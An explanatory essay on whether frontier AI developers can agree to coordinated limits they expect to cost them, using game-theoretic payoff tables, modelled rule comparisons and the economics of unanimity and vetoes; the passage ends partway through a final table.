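# Can frontier AI developers agree to rules that they expect to cost them?

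## What it means to agree to a rule one expects to lose from

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 they include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta. These companies compete for the lead in AI, but several of their leaders say it is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and they have begun to propose limits that would apply to all the companies at once. Under such limits, a developer would lose money, time or part of its lead. Whether companies that expect these losses can still agree to a binding rule is a question about incentives, and most of the tools for studying it come from game theory and the economics of bargaining.

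A common complaint in 2026 was that no frontier AI developer can slow down alone. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of these developers, described each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for coordinated limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each company can slow its own work but not the work of the others.

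### An argument that agreement is impossible

From this complaint it is a short step to a general argument:

1. A developer signs a rule only if it expects to do at least as well with the rule as without it.
2. Any rule that matters costs some developer.
3. No one can compel a developer to sign.

So the developers never all agree to a rule that matters. (Strictly, the argument shows only that somebody stays out. That is enough to sink the rule if the others refuse to go ahead without the missing company.)

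Each premise can be denied. Developers might sign even when they do not expect to do as well, because companies have motives other than profit. Founders may care what happens to the rest of the world, and staff may threaten to leave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That is a chief executive's account of his own company, and investors push towards profit: Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large share offerings, although OpenAI had put its own off beyond 2026. A defender of the argument can reply that "doing well" should cover everything the developer cares about, including its conscience. The reply works, but it makes it harder to claim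 that rules leave somebody worse off. If the developer's fear of a catastrophe counts towards how well it does, a rule that hurts its sales may still leave it better off by its own standards.

That claim can also fail on purely commercial grounds. If every developer's work adds to a risk that would ruin all of them, a rule that slows everyone might be worth more to each company than the sales it gives up. Or the companies that gain from a rule might pay those that lose from it, so that none ends up worse off.

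Legislatures can compel developers to follow a rule. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote on 30 November, in a line quoted by Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. According to the same report, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his first essay. The premise that no one can compel a developer is therefore close to accurate for 2026, but much shakier as a forecast. The forecast matters to a company deciding now because its decision depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses.

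### Gross cost and net loss

A rule can cost a developer something in two senses. The developer bears a gross cost when it gives something up to keep the rule, such as a delayed product, idle researchers, or chips that it has paid for but may not use as it likes. It suffers a net loss when, with everything counted, it ends up worse off than it would have been without the rule. Suppose a rule costs a developer $2 billion in postponed sales but saves it $3 billion that it would otherwise have spent keeping up with rivals. The gross cost is $2 billion, but the developer comes out $1 billion ahead. If the rule saves it only $1 billion, the gross cost is the same, but the developer has a net loss of $1 billion.

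The argument is valid only if "costs" means net loss, because a developer that expects to gain overall has no reason to refuse a rule just because it imposes some costs. But the evidence people offer for the premise is nearly always of gross cost. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments that it would still owe during a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.) OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*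 (2026), it later gave the competitive cost of that pause as a reason for common standards.

Both companies acted while their rivals remained free to carry on. Their losses therefore probably overstate what a company would lose if all of them held back, since part of the damage from pausing alone comes from rivals gaining ground. A common rule would remove some of that part, or all of it if everyone stopped on the same terms. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would still think a pause undesirable if it included all relevant parties. The objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but Amodei's other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely, still would.

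### Worse off than what?

A rule causes a developer a net loss if it leaves the developer worse off than it would expect to be with no agreement. This no-agreement baseline can differ greatly from what the developer has today. For example, a company with 40 percent of a market may reject a rule that would leave it with 35 percent. If its share would fall to 30 percent without the rule, the company has turned down a gain because it compared the rule with a share it was going to lose anyway.

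At least three futures might serve as the baseline. The race may continue, with the developer in roughly its present place. A rival may win, and the developer would then lose most of what it was racing for. Or a government may later impose its own rule, which the developer would have had less chance to shape.

Whether a developer expects to lose from a rule depends on what it thinks would happen without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer values its prospects under a proposed compute cap at 70, on a scale where 100 is the best it can hope for. The cap is a loss of 10 if the developer would otherwise keep its lead in a continued race (worth 80), a gain of 50 if a rival would otherwise win (worth 20), and a gain of 15 if it would otherwise face a strict law (worth 55). In practice, the developer is unsure which of these would happen. If it puts the chances at 50, 20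 and 30 percent respectively, its baseline, or expected value without the cap, is 40 + 4 + 16.5 = 60.5, so it agrees to the cap. A more confident developer that values every outcome the same way but puts the chances at 80, 10 and 10 percent has a baseline of 71.5, so it refuses.

By the end of 2026, later regulation was a real possibility, though it is hard to say how likely. Amodei's outline for a law would let the government block models judged unsafe and might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. On the same day, Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a much harsher bill, which would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A developer that thinks such a ban has even a modest chance should accept a stricter negotiated rule than a developer that expects Congress to do nothing.

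"Without the rule" can mean that no developer is bound by it, or that only the developer deciding whether to sign is not. A developer may believe that its rivals will adopt the rule whether or not it joins. It would then compare signing with staying unrestricted while its rivals hold back, which may be the most profitable outcome of all. So even when a rule would leave every developer better off than no agreement, it can be hard to get them to sign.

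### Signing, complying and the kind of rule

Participation means signing an agreement, and compliance means keeping to it afterwards. They need separate incentives because they happen at different times. When a developer signs, it compares a world with the rule to a world without it. Six months later, when it has half trained a promising model and its rivals have already promised to follow the rule, it compares keeping the rule with quietly breaking it. A developer can therefore sign in good faith and still be strongly tempted to break the rule later. Conversely, a company may refuse to sign because it knows that courts would punish a breach and it would have to comply.

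For the same reason, a voluntary agreement can still be binding. Nobody has to enter a contract, but it binds those who do. So even if no one can compel a developer to sign, a developer that has signed can be compelled to comply, provided that competition law allows rivals to make such a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues order their own proposals from voluntary disclosure to legislation. A company first publishes who has the power to stop a project, which it can do without anyone's consent. A contract then gives an outsider that power, and finally a law secures the arrangement. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the supervised banks before statute made it binding.

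Rules can also be divided into procedural rules, which require tests, audits, reports or controls without limiting the speed of development, and speed rules, which limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is procedural. It commits the signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address the pace of development.

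The clearest proposal for a speed rule comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means a stronger model at that stage. It does not measure what the second stage, reinforcement learning, adds, so a limit on loss alone would leave developers free to push ahead there. The proposal also shows that the two kinds of rule can be combined, since progress on a procedural matter (monitoring) would lift the limit on speed.

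Six companies signed the accord, but whether it counts as "a rule that matters" depends on how we define the phrase. If a rule matters only when it hurts a signatory, then the premise that every rule that matters leaves some developer worse off is true by definition. A better definition is that a rule matters if it changes what developers do in a way that lowers the risk. Whether such a rule must leave anyone with a net loss is then an open question. The accord does not settle it, since a developer may have signed precisely because so little was at stake.

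### Two games that look alike from inside

Game theory describes situations like this one by listing what each player gets for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes it stable, but it need not be good for anybody.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose to restrain their work or to race. In the tables below the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

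| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is A's "dominant" choice because it is better whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 1 each, even though both would get 3 if both restrained.

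The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. One payoff changes. Racing while the other restrains now brings 2 instead of 4:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. There are two stable outcomes in which both developers make a definite choice, one where both restrain and one where both race. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

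If both developers would race without an agreement, a pact to restrain raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3 in either game. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. So the argument from three premises, which concerns participation, does not rule out a pact in either game. Even in the dilemma, where a developer gives up 1 by restraining alongside its rival (it gets 3 instead of 4), it still ends 2 above the baseline.

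In the dilemma, the obstacle to a pact is compliance. Once B has promised, A gains 1 by breaking its own promise, so the expected penalty for cheating must exceed 1. If an inspector would catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is more than a developer gets by keeping the rule. Poor verification can therefore make an agreement unworkable even when both sides sincerely want it. Repeated dealings can replace a penalty, because a developer that cheats today may face an all-out race tomorrow. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) notes that this works only if the players are patient, expect to keep meeting and can see what the others do, and argues that AI development does not meet these conditions.

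In the stag hunt, a pact to restrain is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it without any outside authority. The difficulty is that each must be confident enough that the others will keep it too. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A does better to restrain when p is above one half. The confidence required in each rival rises quickly with more players. Suppose five developers face the same payoffs and a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. Each then needs to be more than 50 percent sure that all four rivals will restrain, which means about 84 percent confidence in each one if their choices are independent. Promises provide limited assurance, because even a developer that intends to race gains if its rival restrains (it gets 2 instead of 1) and so has a reason to promise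 restraint falsely. Inspection helps more because it lets each developer see that the others have stopped, which is enough here without punishment.

A less hopeful possibility is that both sides prefer the race to a pact. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player gets 2 per round if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Restraint is a net loss for both players, so the argument from three premises holds here. But these per-round payoffs leave out the risk of disaster that unsafe play builds up. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. When the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, both players do better if both are safe.

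Commentators disagree about which of these games the frontier developers are playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and Dasdan agrees that racing dominates. In Fudenberg and Koh's formal model, presented in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the answer depends on the level of danger, and at intermediate levels racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper about rival countries, derives separate conditions for the front-runner to pause when its rival pauses and to pause when its rival races. In the stag hunt, a player pauses only if its rival does, while in the prisoner's dilemma it races whatever its rival does.

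The complaint that no developer can slow down alone concerns only the case where the rival races. In both tables, a developer in that case gets 0 for slowing down and 1 for racing, so the complaint is true in both games. Nor does public support for common limits show which game developers are in, since a developer in a dilemma would also prefer shared limits (3) to a race (1) and would have every reason to say so. A developer's response to seeing its rivals stop would distinguish the games, but no developer was in that position in 2026.

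## Which developers bear the cost of which rules

The two tables above give both developers the same payoffs, but real developers differ, and a rule that hardly affects one may put another out of business. The leader has the most capable models, and the followers have less capable ones. Some developers own far more compute (chips, and the data centres that run them) than others. Some depend on this year's revenue from customers, while others belong to a company with plenty of other income. Open-weight publishers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. A company can fit several of these descriptions.

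### Rules on research

The simplest speed rule is a pause on capability research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* to enforce a pause by making companies spend all their compute running trained models for outside customers. Any compute that customers did not want would have to sit idle. A pause therefore hurts a developer least if it has more customers than it can serve, and most if it bought its chips for research and has little to sell. It also hurts a developer that publishes its model weights, because users can run its models on their own machines. During the pause, the leader keeps the best product and followers lose their chance to overtake it.

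Developers with the most compute lose most from a cap on the compute used to train a model, because they can no longer use their extra chips to train a stronger one. A developer that would have stayed below the cap anyway loses nothing. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. Under a cap on training alone, developers with extra chips could still use them to run more capable systems.

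A limit on the share of compute used for research works differently because every developer gives up a fraction of whatever it has. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70 percent of compute must serve outside customers and at least 25 percent must go to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A developer that already sells most of its compute has less to change than one that uses most of it for research. But prices will probably fall if every developer has to offer more inference at once, so the rule may be less attractive than it looks to a company that depends on sales.

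The project adds two conditions that would also affect developers unevenly. Developers could not train on customers' data, which would most disadvantage the company with the most users. They would also have to publish nearly all the work done with the safety share, so that any developer that used it for capability research would pay for all of that research and share the results with competitors. The leader has the most valuable secrets to lose through publication. According to the project, very strict publication rules might lead companies to keep their best code out of safety research, which would make the research less useful.

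Another rule would require developers to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The leader would lose the most, because its newest model may be its best research tool. A follower could have tools as good as the leader's if it were allowed to use the leader's older public models. How much a developer expects to lose also depends on what it believes about AI progress. The project notes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly speed up its own development may accept the delay because they expect it to make little difference.

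### Rules on risk and release

A risk ceiling limits the danger a developer may create and lets it choose how to stay below the limit. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors making the estimate. More capable models are generally more dangerous, so the leader is likely to reach the ceiling first. But a developer that is good at safety can build more capable models under the same ceiling. A leader with strong safety research might therefore prefer a risk ceiling to a compute limit, which doesn't depend on how safe its models are. The project also warns that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be much harder with a compute rule that applied equally to everyone. A developer on bad terms with its government should count this risk against a ceiling.

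A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use. A rule can require one without setting a numerical ceiling. Much of the expense is fixed, since a small developer may need almost as many tests and specialists as a large one, with less revenue to pay for them. Safety cases are also harder to make for open-weight models. The case for a closed model can rely on the developer monitoring the model and withdrawing it if something goes wrong, but a developer gives up both options when it releases the weights.

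Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a limit on deployment that would require outside tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. This would most hurt a developer that needs revenue now, because it has already paid to train a model it cannot sell. A developer with other income can wait, and it can use the unreleased model for its own research unless another rule forbids it. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator has reason to be stricter with an open-weight publisher before release.

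The wording of such a rule can leave developers with almost no burden. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a federal framework in which a government agency must test models before release but cannot block their release. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer can release the model. Under this framework, developers lose little beyond the cost of the tests and some time.

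### Six rules in one model

To decide whether a rule is worth accepting, a developer also has to know how long the delay would be and how much danger the rule would remove. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates both for six rules. Two are the AI Futures Project's compute floors (minimum shares for customers and safety) and its delay on research models. The other four are a risk ceiling, a pause that gives the freed compute to customers, a pause that gives it to safety research, and a "safety floor" that moves compute from customers to safety and leaves capability research unchanged.

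The model follows a single developer from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. At this pace, the transition takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control along the way. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

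The danger at any moment, or hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, h is the monthly danger of operating a model that capable, k is the danger added by each further unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Slower development means more months of exposure to h, but it also gives safety research more time to increase S. So whether delay lowers the total risk depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan infers a value from the AI Futures Project's guess that good risk regulation could cut the 75 percent to about 40. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and finds that, for the guess to hold, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

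Gan then adjusts each rule so that it delays the developer by at most a year (the safety floor causes no delay). The table shows how many percentage points each rule then takes off the 75% chance of catastrophe, at four levels of safety productivity relative to the fitted value. A negative number means the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | A quarter | Half | Fitted value | 1.5 times |
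|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15.3 | 34.7 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| Pause, compute to safety | 20.8 | 35.0 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
| Safety floor | 7.4 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 41.0 |
| Pause, compute to customers | 6.4 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Risk ceiling | −24.5 | −20.8 | 10.5 | 60.1 |
| Delay on research models | −12.1 | −6.4 | 6.8 | 20.3 |

The risk ceiling's results depend most on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling doesn't restrict the developer for about the first 13 months, when the hazard is low, and then holds it back while its models are most dangerous. If safety research is weak, the developer spends extra months running dangerous models and learns little from them. But if safety research becomes three times more productive as a result of better models, the later months are more valuable, and the ceiling cuts the risk most, by 65.0 points against 63.2 for the compute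 floors. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of its options, partly because it wants most of the slowdown to come late. That preference is sound if stronger models make safety research much more productive, but risky otherwise. The compute floors and the pause with safety research are safer choices for someone who doesn't know whether they will, since both cut the risk by at least 15 points in all ten versions of safety research that Gan tries.

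Gan resets the ceiling for every column of the table to keep the delay at a year, but negotiators would have to choose one ceiling in advance. If they chose the ceiling that gives a one-year delay at the fitted productivity, the delay would be 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. With a fixed research share, the delay stays the same and the risk varies, so a developer can estimate how much time it will give up. A developer that signs a ceiling may be agreeing to a delay of one year or four, which makes it hard to compare the ceiling with the no-agreement baseline. Developers that trust their own safety research have less to fear from this uncertainty.

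Gan also works out when a developer could promise to respect the ceiling and still finish within 30 months (the original 18 plus a year). Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. At the fitted productivity, removing that excess would take 17.2 months with all compute on safety. No plan can therefore work if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Gan constructs a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer does only safety research for a year, by which time its compute has quadrupled. It then follows the original full-speed path using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and puts the rest into safety.

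Under this plan, customers lose all of the value of the developer's services over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. Gan does not model revenue. A company that depends on current sales could hardly survive two years with nothing to sell, but a division of a rich company might. Knowing that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted value would allow a plan under which customers lose about half of the value over the first two years and 4.1 percent over five.

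The results depend on the simplifying assumptions that the developer always obeys the rule and that rivals matter only through the one-year limit on delay. The 75 percent is also high. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 percent. A developer that accepts such figures would expect much less benefit from the same year of delay.

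### Equalising and proportional rules

A year's delay matters less to a developer if its rivals lose a year too. A proportional rule slows every developer but leaves their relative positions unchanged, while an equalising rule narrows the leader's advantage.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Suppose that developers A and B have equally capable models, but A has four times as much research compute. A then advances twice as fast. If a proportional rule, such as a share limit, cuts both companies' research compute to a quarter, both halve their speed and A is still twice as fast. If an equalising rule instead caps research compute at the amount B already uses, A slows to B's speed and B's speed doesn't change.

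Delaying research models usually narrows the leader's advantage over other developers. A risk ceiling usually does too, unless the leader is also ahead in safety. Blocking the release of dangerous models narrows the leader's advantage in the market for AI services, because the most capable model is likely to be blocked first, but it may not slow the leader's research. Requiring a safety case can widen the leader's advantage, because the fixed costs are a greater burden on small developers.

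A pause for everyone is partly equalising, although it looks proportional. Gan (2026) models two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*, one of them six months behind the other. If both pause, the gap in capability stays the same but their compute keeps growing, so the follower could close the gap faster. At the start, it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. A leader that agrees to a long pause therefore keeps its lead in capability, but the follower would need much less time to close it.

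The loss is larger when the rule binds only the leader. In the same model, the leader's safety margin (how long it could stand still before the follower caught up) never falls below 9.9 months if both race. If the rule binds only the leader, the margin falls to 4.5 months under compute floors that leave 5 percent for research, 3.9 months under a delay on research models and 1.5 months under a risk ceiling. A 12-month pause uses up the whole margin. These figures are for countries, but the same reasoning applies to a company that holds back while its competitors do not. In Gan's model of three competing developers, a common research share leaves each developer's chance of winning the commercial prize unchanged, because they all still finish together.

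A follower may welcome a compute cap or a risk ceiling that the leader resists, since the follower can keep advancing while the leader waits. The leader may welcome a short pause or a share limit, which protects its position, while a follower that expected to overtake it has more to lose. If a rule slows the leader, a follower that mostly copies it soon has less to copy, even if the rule does not apply to the follower. In Gan's two-country example, 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, though this figure is implied by the model's assumptions and is not a measurement.

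### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose that a large developer and a less efficient rival sell the same service at $10 a unit, the lowest price at which the rival can stay in business. A new safety rule adds $1 to the large developer's cost per unit and $3 to the rival's. If the price rises to $13 and the large developer sells as much as before, it earns $2 more on every unit. It has a gross cost but a net gain, so it would support the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety. Its customers would pay $3 more per unit, which is one reason competition authorities take an interest in such rules.

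Critics of AI regulation charge that this is why leading developers ask for it, and they can cite parts of Amodei's proposal. Besides testing, which has large fixed costs, the proposal would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights with strong security. It is hard to see how an open-weight publisher could comply, while Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, would have to change much less. Anthropic also plans to spend substantial money supporting the proposal.

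Defenders can reply that the testing requirement spares small companies because it applies only above a threshold of training compute. A government veto would also be most likely to stop the most capable models, including Anthropic's own. And Google or Meta can easily pay for tests, so the rule would do little to weaken Anthropic's strongest competitors. These are good points against the simplest version of the charge, but they are weaker against a version about future competitors, because a growing company would face the full cost just as it became a threat to the leaders.

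Public statements do little to distinguish the motives. OpenAI says that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules. A developer would say this whether it feared a catastrophe or expected to do well under federal rules.

The rules a developer supports while it is ahead are better evidence of its motives. A leader that wants to raise its rivals' costs has a reason to favour expensive paperwork and to oppose rules that would narrow its lead. The common limits on model capability proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist would stop whichever developer reached them first. Self-interest of this kind would be a good explanation if OpenAI pressed for the limits only after falling behind, but a poor one if it did so while in the lead. Sacrifices that a developer makes alone are also some evidence of its motives. Anthropic's six-week delay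 in training its next model did not raise anyone else's costs, although it may have improved the company's reputation.

The best way to test whether a developer supports a rule for safety or to burden smaller competitors would be to offer the same safety at a lower cost to those competitors. A government could pay for small developers' safety tests, or charge every company in proportion to its revenue while keeping the standards the same. A developer that wanted only safety would have little reason to object, but one that hoped to burden its rivals would lose most of what it wanted. Many developers probably have both motives, which makes them easier to sign up, but their smaller rivals would be wise to settle who pays for the safety tests before signing.

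## When every developer can gain from the same rule

A rule on AI development usually changes both how dangerous the race is and who is likely to win it. A developer whose chance of winning falls may still benefit if the race becomes much safer, so even the leader can gain from a rule that narrows its lead. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off.

### Three developers and one prize

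Developers A, B and C are racing for a prize worth 100, which goes to the winner alone. If the race ends in catastrophe, nobody gets anything. Without a rule, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. If there is no catastrophe, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, B has 30 percent and C has 10 percent. A's no-agreement baseline, meaning its expected payoff without a rule, is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42. The same calculation gives baselines of 21 for B and 7 for C.

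An equalising rule, perhaps a cap on research compute, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent and brings the developers' chances of winning closer together, to 40 percent for A, 35 percent for B and 25 percent for C. A now expects 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36, B expects 31.5 and C expects 22.5. The total rises from 70 to 90, but A expects 6 less than before.

Because A is worse off, the rule is only a *potential* Pareto improvement, meaning that the parties that gain could compensate the ones that lose and still be better off. B and C gain 26 between them, so they could give A the 6 it loses and keep 20. But rivals may find that payment hard to arrange. Without it, A has a net loss and will veto the rule under unanimity, which requires every party's consent.

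A would accept the rule if the race were more dangerous. The rule cuts A's chance of winning by a third, from 60 percent to 40, so A breaks even only if its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1.5 times as high with the rule as without it. That chance is 90 percent with the rule, so it would have to be 60 percent or less without it, and A accepts if it puts the chance of catastrophe without the rule at 40 percent or more. Two leaders in the same position could vote differently because one put that chance at 30 percent and the other at 45.

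The total payoff is a poor guide to which rules developers will accept. In a model of competing labs, Gan's benchmark for coordination is the single research share that gives the labs the largest joint payoff. Looking only at the total does little harm there, because a common share doesn't change any lab's odds of winning. It can be very misleading when a rule does change those odds. Suppose a rule shut A down and left B and C with odds of 60 and 40 percent. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, B would expect 54, C 36 and A nothing, yet the total would again be 90.

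### The case for giving everyone a veto

If two votes out of three were enough, B and C could impose the equalising rule on A, or shut it down. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell worried about similar treatment of taxpayers. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) describes his 1896 proposal that parliament should approve public spending unanimously, or nearly so, and should decide on each project and who pays for it at the same time. Wicksell wanted taxpayers to have the same protection as shoppers, who never need to pay more for something than they think it is worth. He argued that if a project's benefits exceed its costs, the costs can in theory always be divided so that everyone is better off. If parliament can find no division that everyone accepts, that proves the project is not worth doing.

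Wicksell expected a parliament with many vetoes to get a lot done, because people would stop fighting useful projects once they knew that nobody could charge them more than they had agreed to pay. The same could be true of frontier developers. A leading developer has good reason to stay away from any rule-making body in which rivals can outvote it, but it would risk much less by joining if it had a veto.

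In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock extended the argument from taxes to collective decisions in general. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* (1962) connects it to Pareto's standard. Economists have no reliable way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, so the only good evidence that a change leaves nobody worse off is that everybody agrees to it. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of several owners who drill into the same pool of oil. Each owner's drilling leaves less for the others, so all of them could gain from a limit. But an owner with more modern equipment than the rest may support a limit and still vote against the quotas that the majority prefers. A is in much the same position when B and C propose a compute cap.

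Buchanan and Tullock call the harm that a majority does to such an owner an external cost, the term economists also use for the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours. In another chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they argue that a person's expected external costs fall as more people must consent to a decision, and reach zero only when everyone must consent.

This argument takes the baseline for granted. A's veto is worth 42 to A because A is ahead in a race, and when A uses it, B and C still face a 30 percent chance of catastrophe that they would have voted to reduce. Rae (1975) makes a similar criticism of Wicksell, Buchanan and Tullock, arguing that vulnerability to other people's authority seems inescapable and that a universal right of consent is impossible. In the example, either B and C impose a rule on A or A imposes a risk on B and C. A can fairly answer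 that B and C are racing too and create part of the risk. That answer doesn't apply to the public, which has no vote in a bargain among developers.

### What the veto costs

Buchanan and Tullock admit that unanimity has a serious drawback. Since every member must agree, each has what they call "a monopoly of an essential resource", its own consent, and can hold out for a better deal. A rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent adds 20 to the developers' total. A can demand all 20 in return for signing. B and C can each do the same, so their demands could total 60.

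With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, A needs a 46.7 percent chance of winning to match its baseline of 42. B needs 23.3 percent and C needs 7.8 percent. These add up to 77.8 percent, which leaves 22.2 percentage points to bargain over. Each developer has a reason to overstate how much it needs.

In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock use town planning to show how much a small step away from unanimity changes bargaining. Some towns let a landowner depart from the planning rules unless 20 percent of the neighbouring owners object. A stubborn neighbour then has reason to accept a modest payment, since the landowner may reach a deal with enough of the others. If every neighbour had to agree, the most stubborn one might hold out for the landowner's entire gain. Buchanan and Tullock therefore think people should weigh what they could lose by being outvoted against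 the time and effort of bargaining, and will often choose to require less than unanimity. A group can adopt such a voting rule unanimously, particularly if its members cannot tell in advance who will be in the minority.

Wicksell accepted approximate unanimity too, partly because he feared that a minority with a veto would obstruct everything. But approximate unanimity is hard to achieve in a very small group. With three developers, requiring all but one to consent would let B and C outvote A, which is what A fears. With six, the number of companies that signed the White House accord, requiring five to consent would prevent any single company from blocking a rule by holding out, and a company would be outvoted only if all the others were against it. Buchanan and Tullock say that small numbers do make bargaining easier, but they also expect similar people to agree more readily than dissimilar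 ones, which is less encouraging for an industry that includes both closed and open-weight developers.

Countries have used their vetoes in this way. Finland and Sweden needed every member's approval to join NATO, and Hanken's *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* describes how Turkey won concessions by taking a tough public stance. Finland and Sweden agreed to lift arms embargoes and adopt counter-terrorism policies that Turkey wanted, and the United States authorised a sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey. Finland and Sweden both joined NATO, but the delay was potentially harmful and the agreement might have failed.

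Buchanan and Tullock are fairly confident that rational parties will eventually agree. They reason that if bargaining fails today, the possible gains will still be there tomorrow, so everyone will have as much reason to try again. This is doubtful in an AI race, because developers keep working during negotiations. By the time they agree, some of the risks that a rule could have prevented will already have been taken or be beyond their control. If the delay meant that a rule could cut the chance of catastrophe only to 20 percent, the gain left to share would be 10 instead of 20. If a catastrophe happened or A won outright, there would be nothing left to negotiate.

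### When two rules are both improvements

A proportional rule avoids A's objection. Suppose that a limit on the share of compute used for research also cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, but leaves the odds of winning at 60, 30 and 10. A then expects 54, B expects 27 and C expects 9. Everyone gains, so this is a Pareto improvement. But the table shows that B and C would do better under the equalising rule. It also includes a compromise with odds halfway between those of the two rules.

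| | Chance of catastrophe | A expects | B expects | C expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | 42 | 21 | 7 | 70 |
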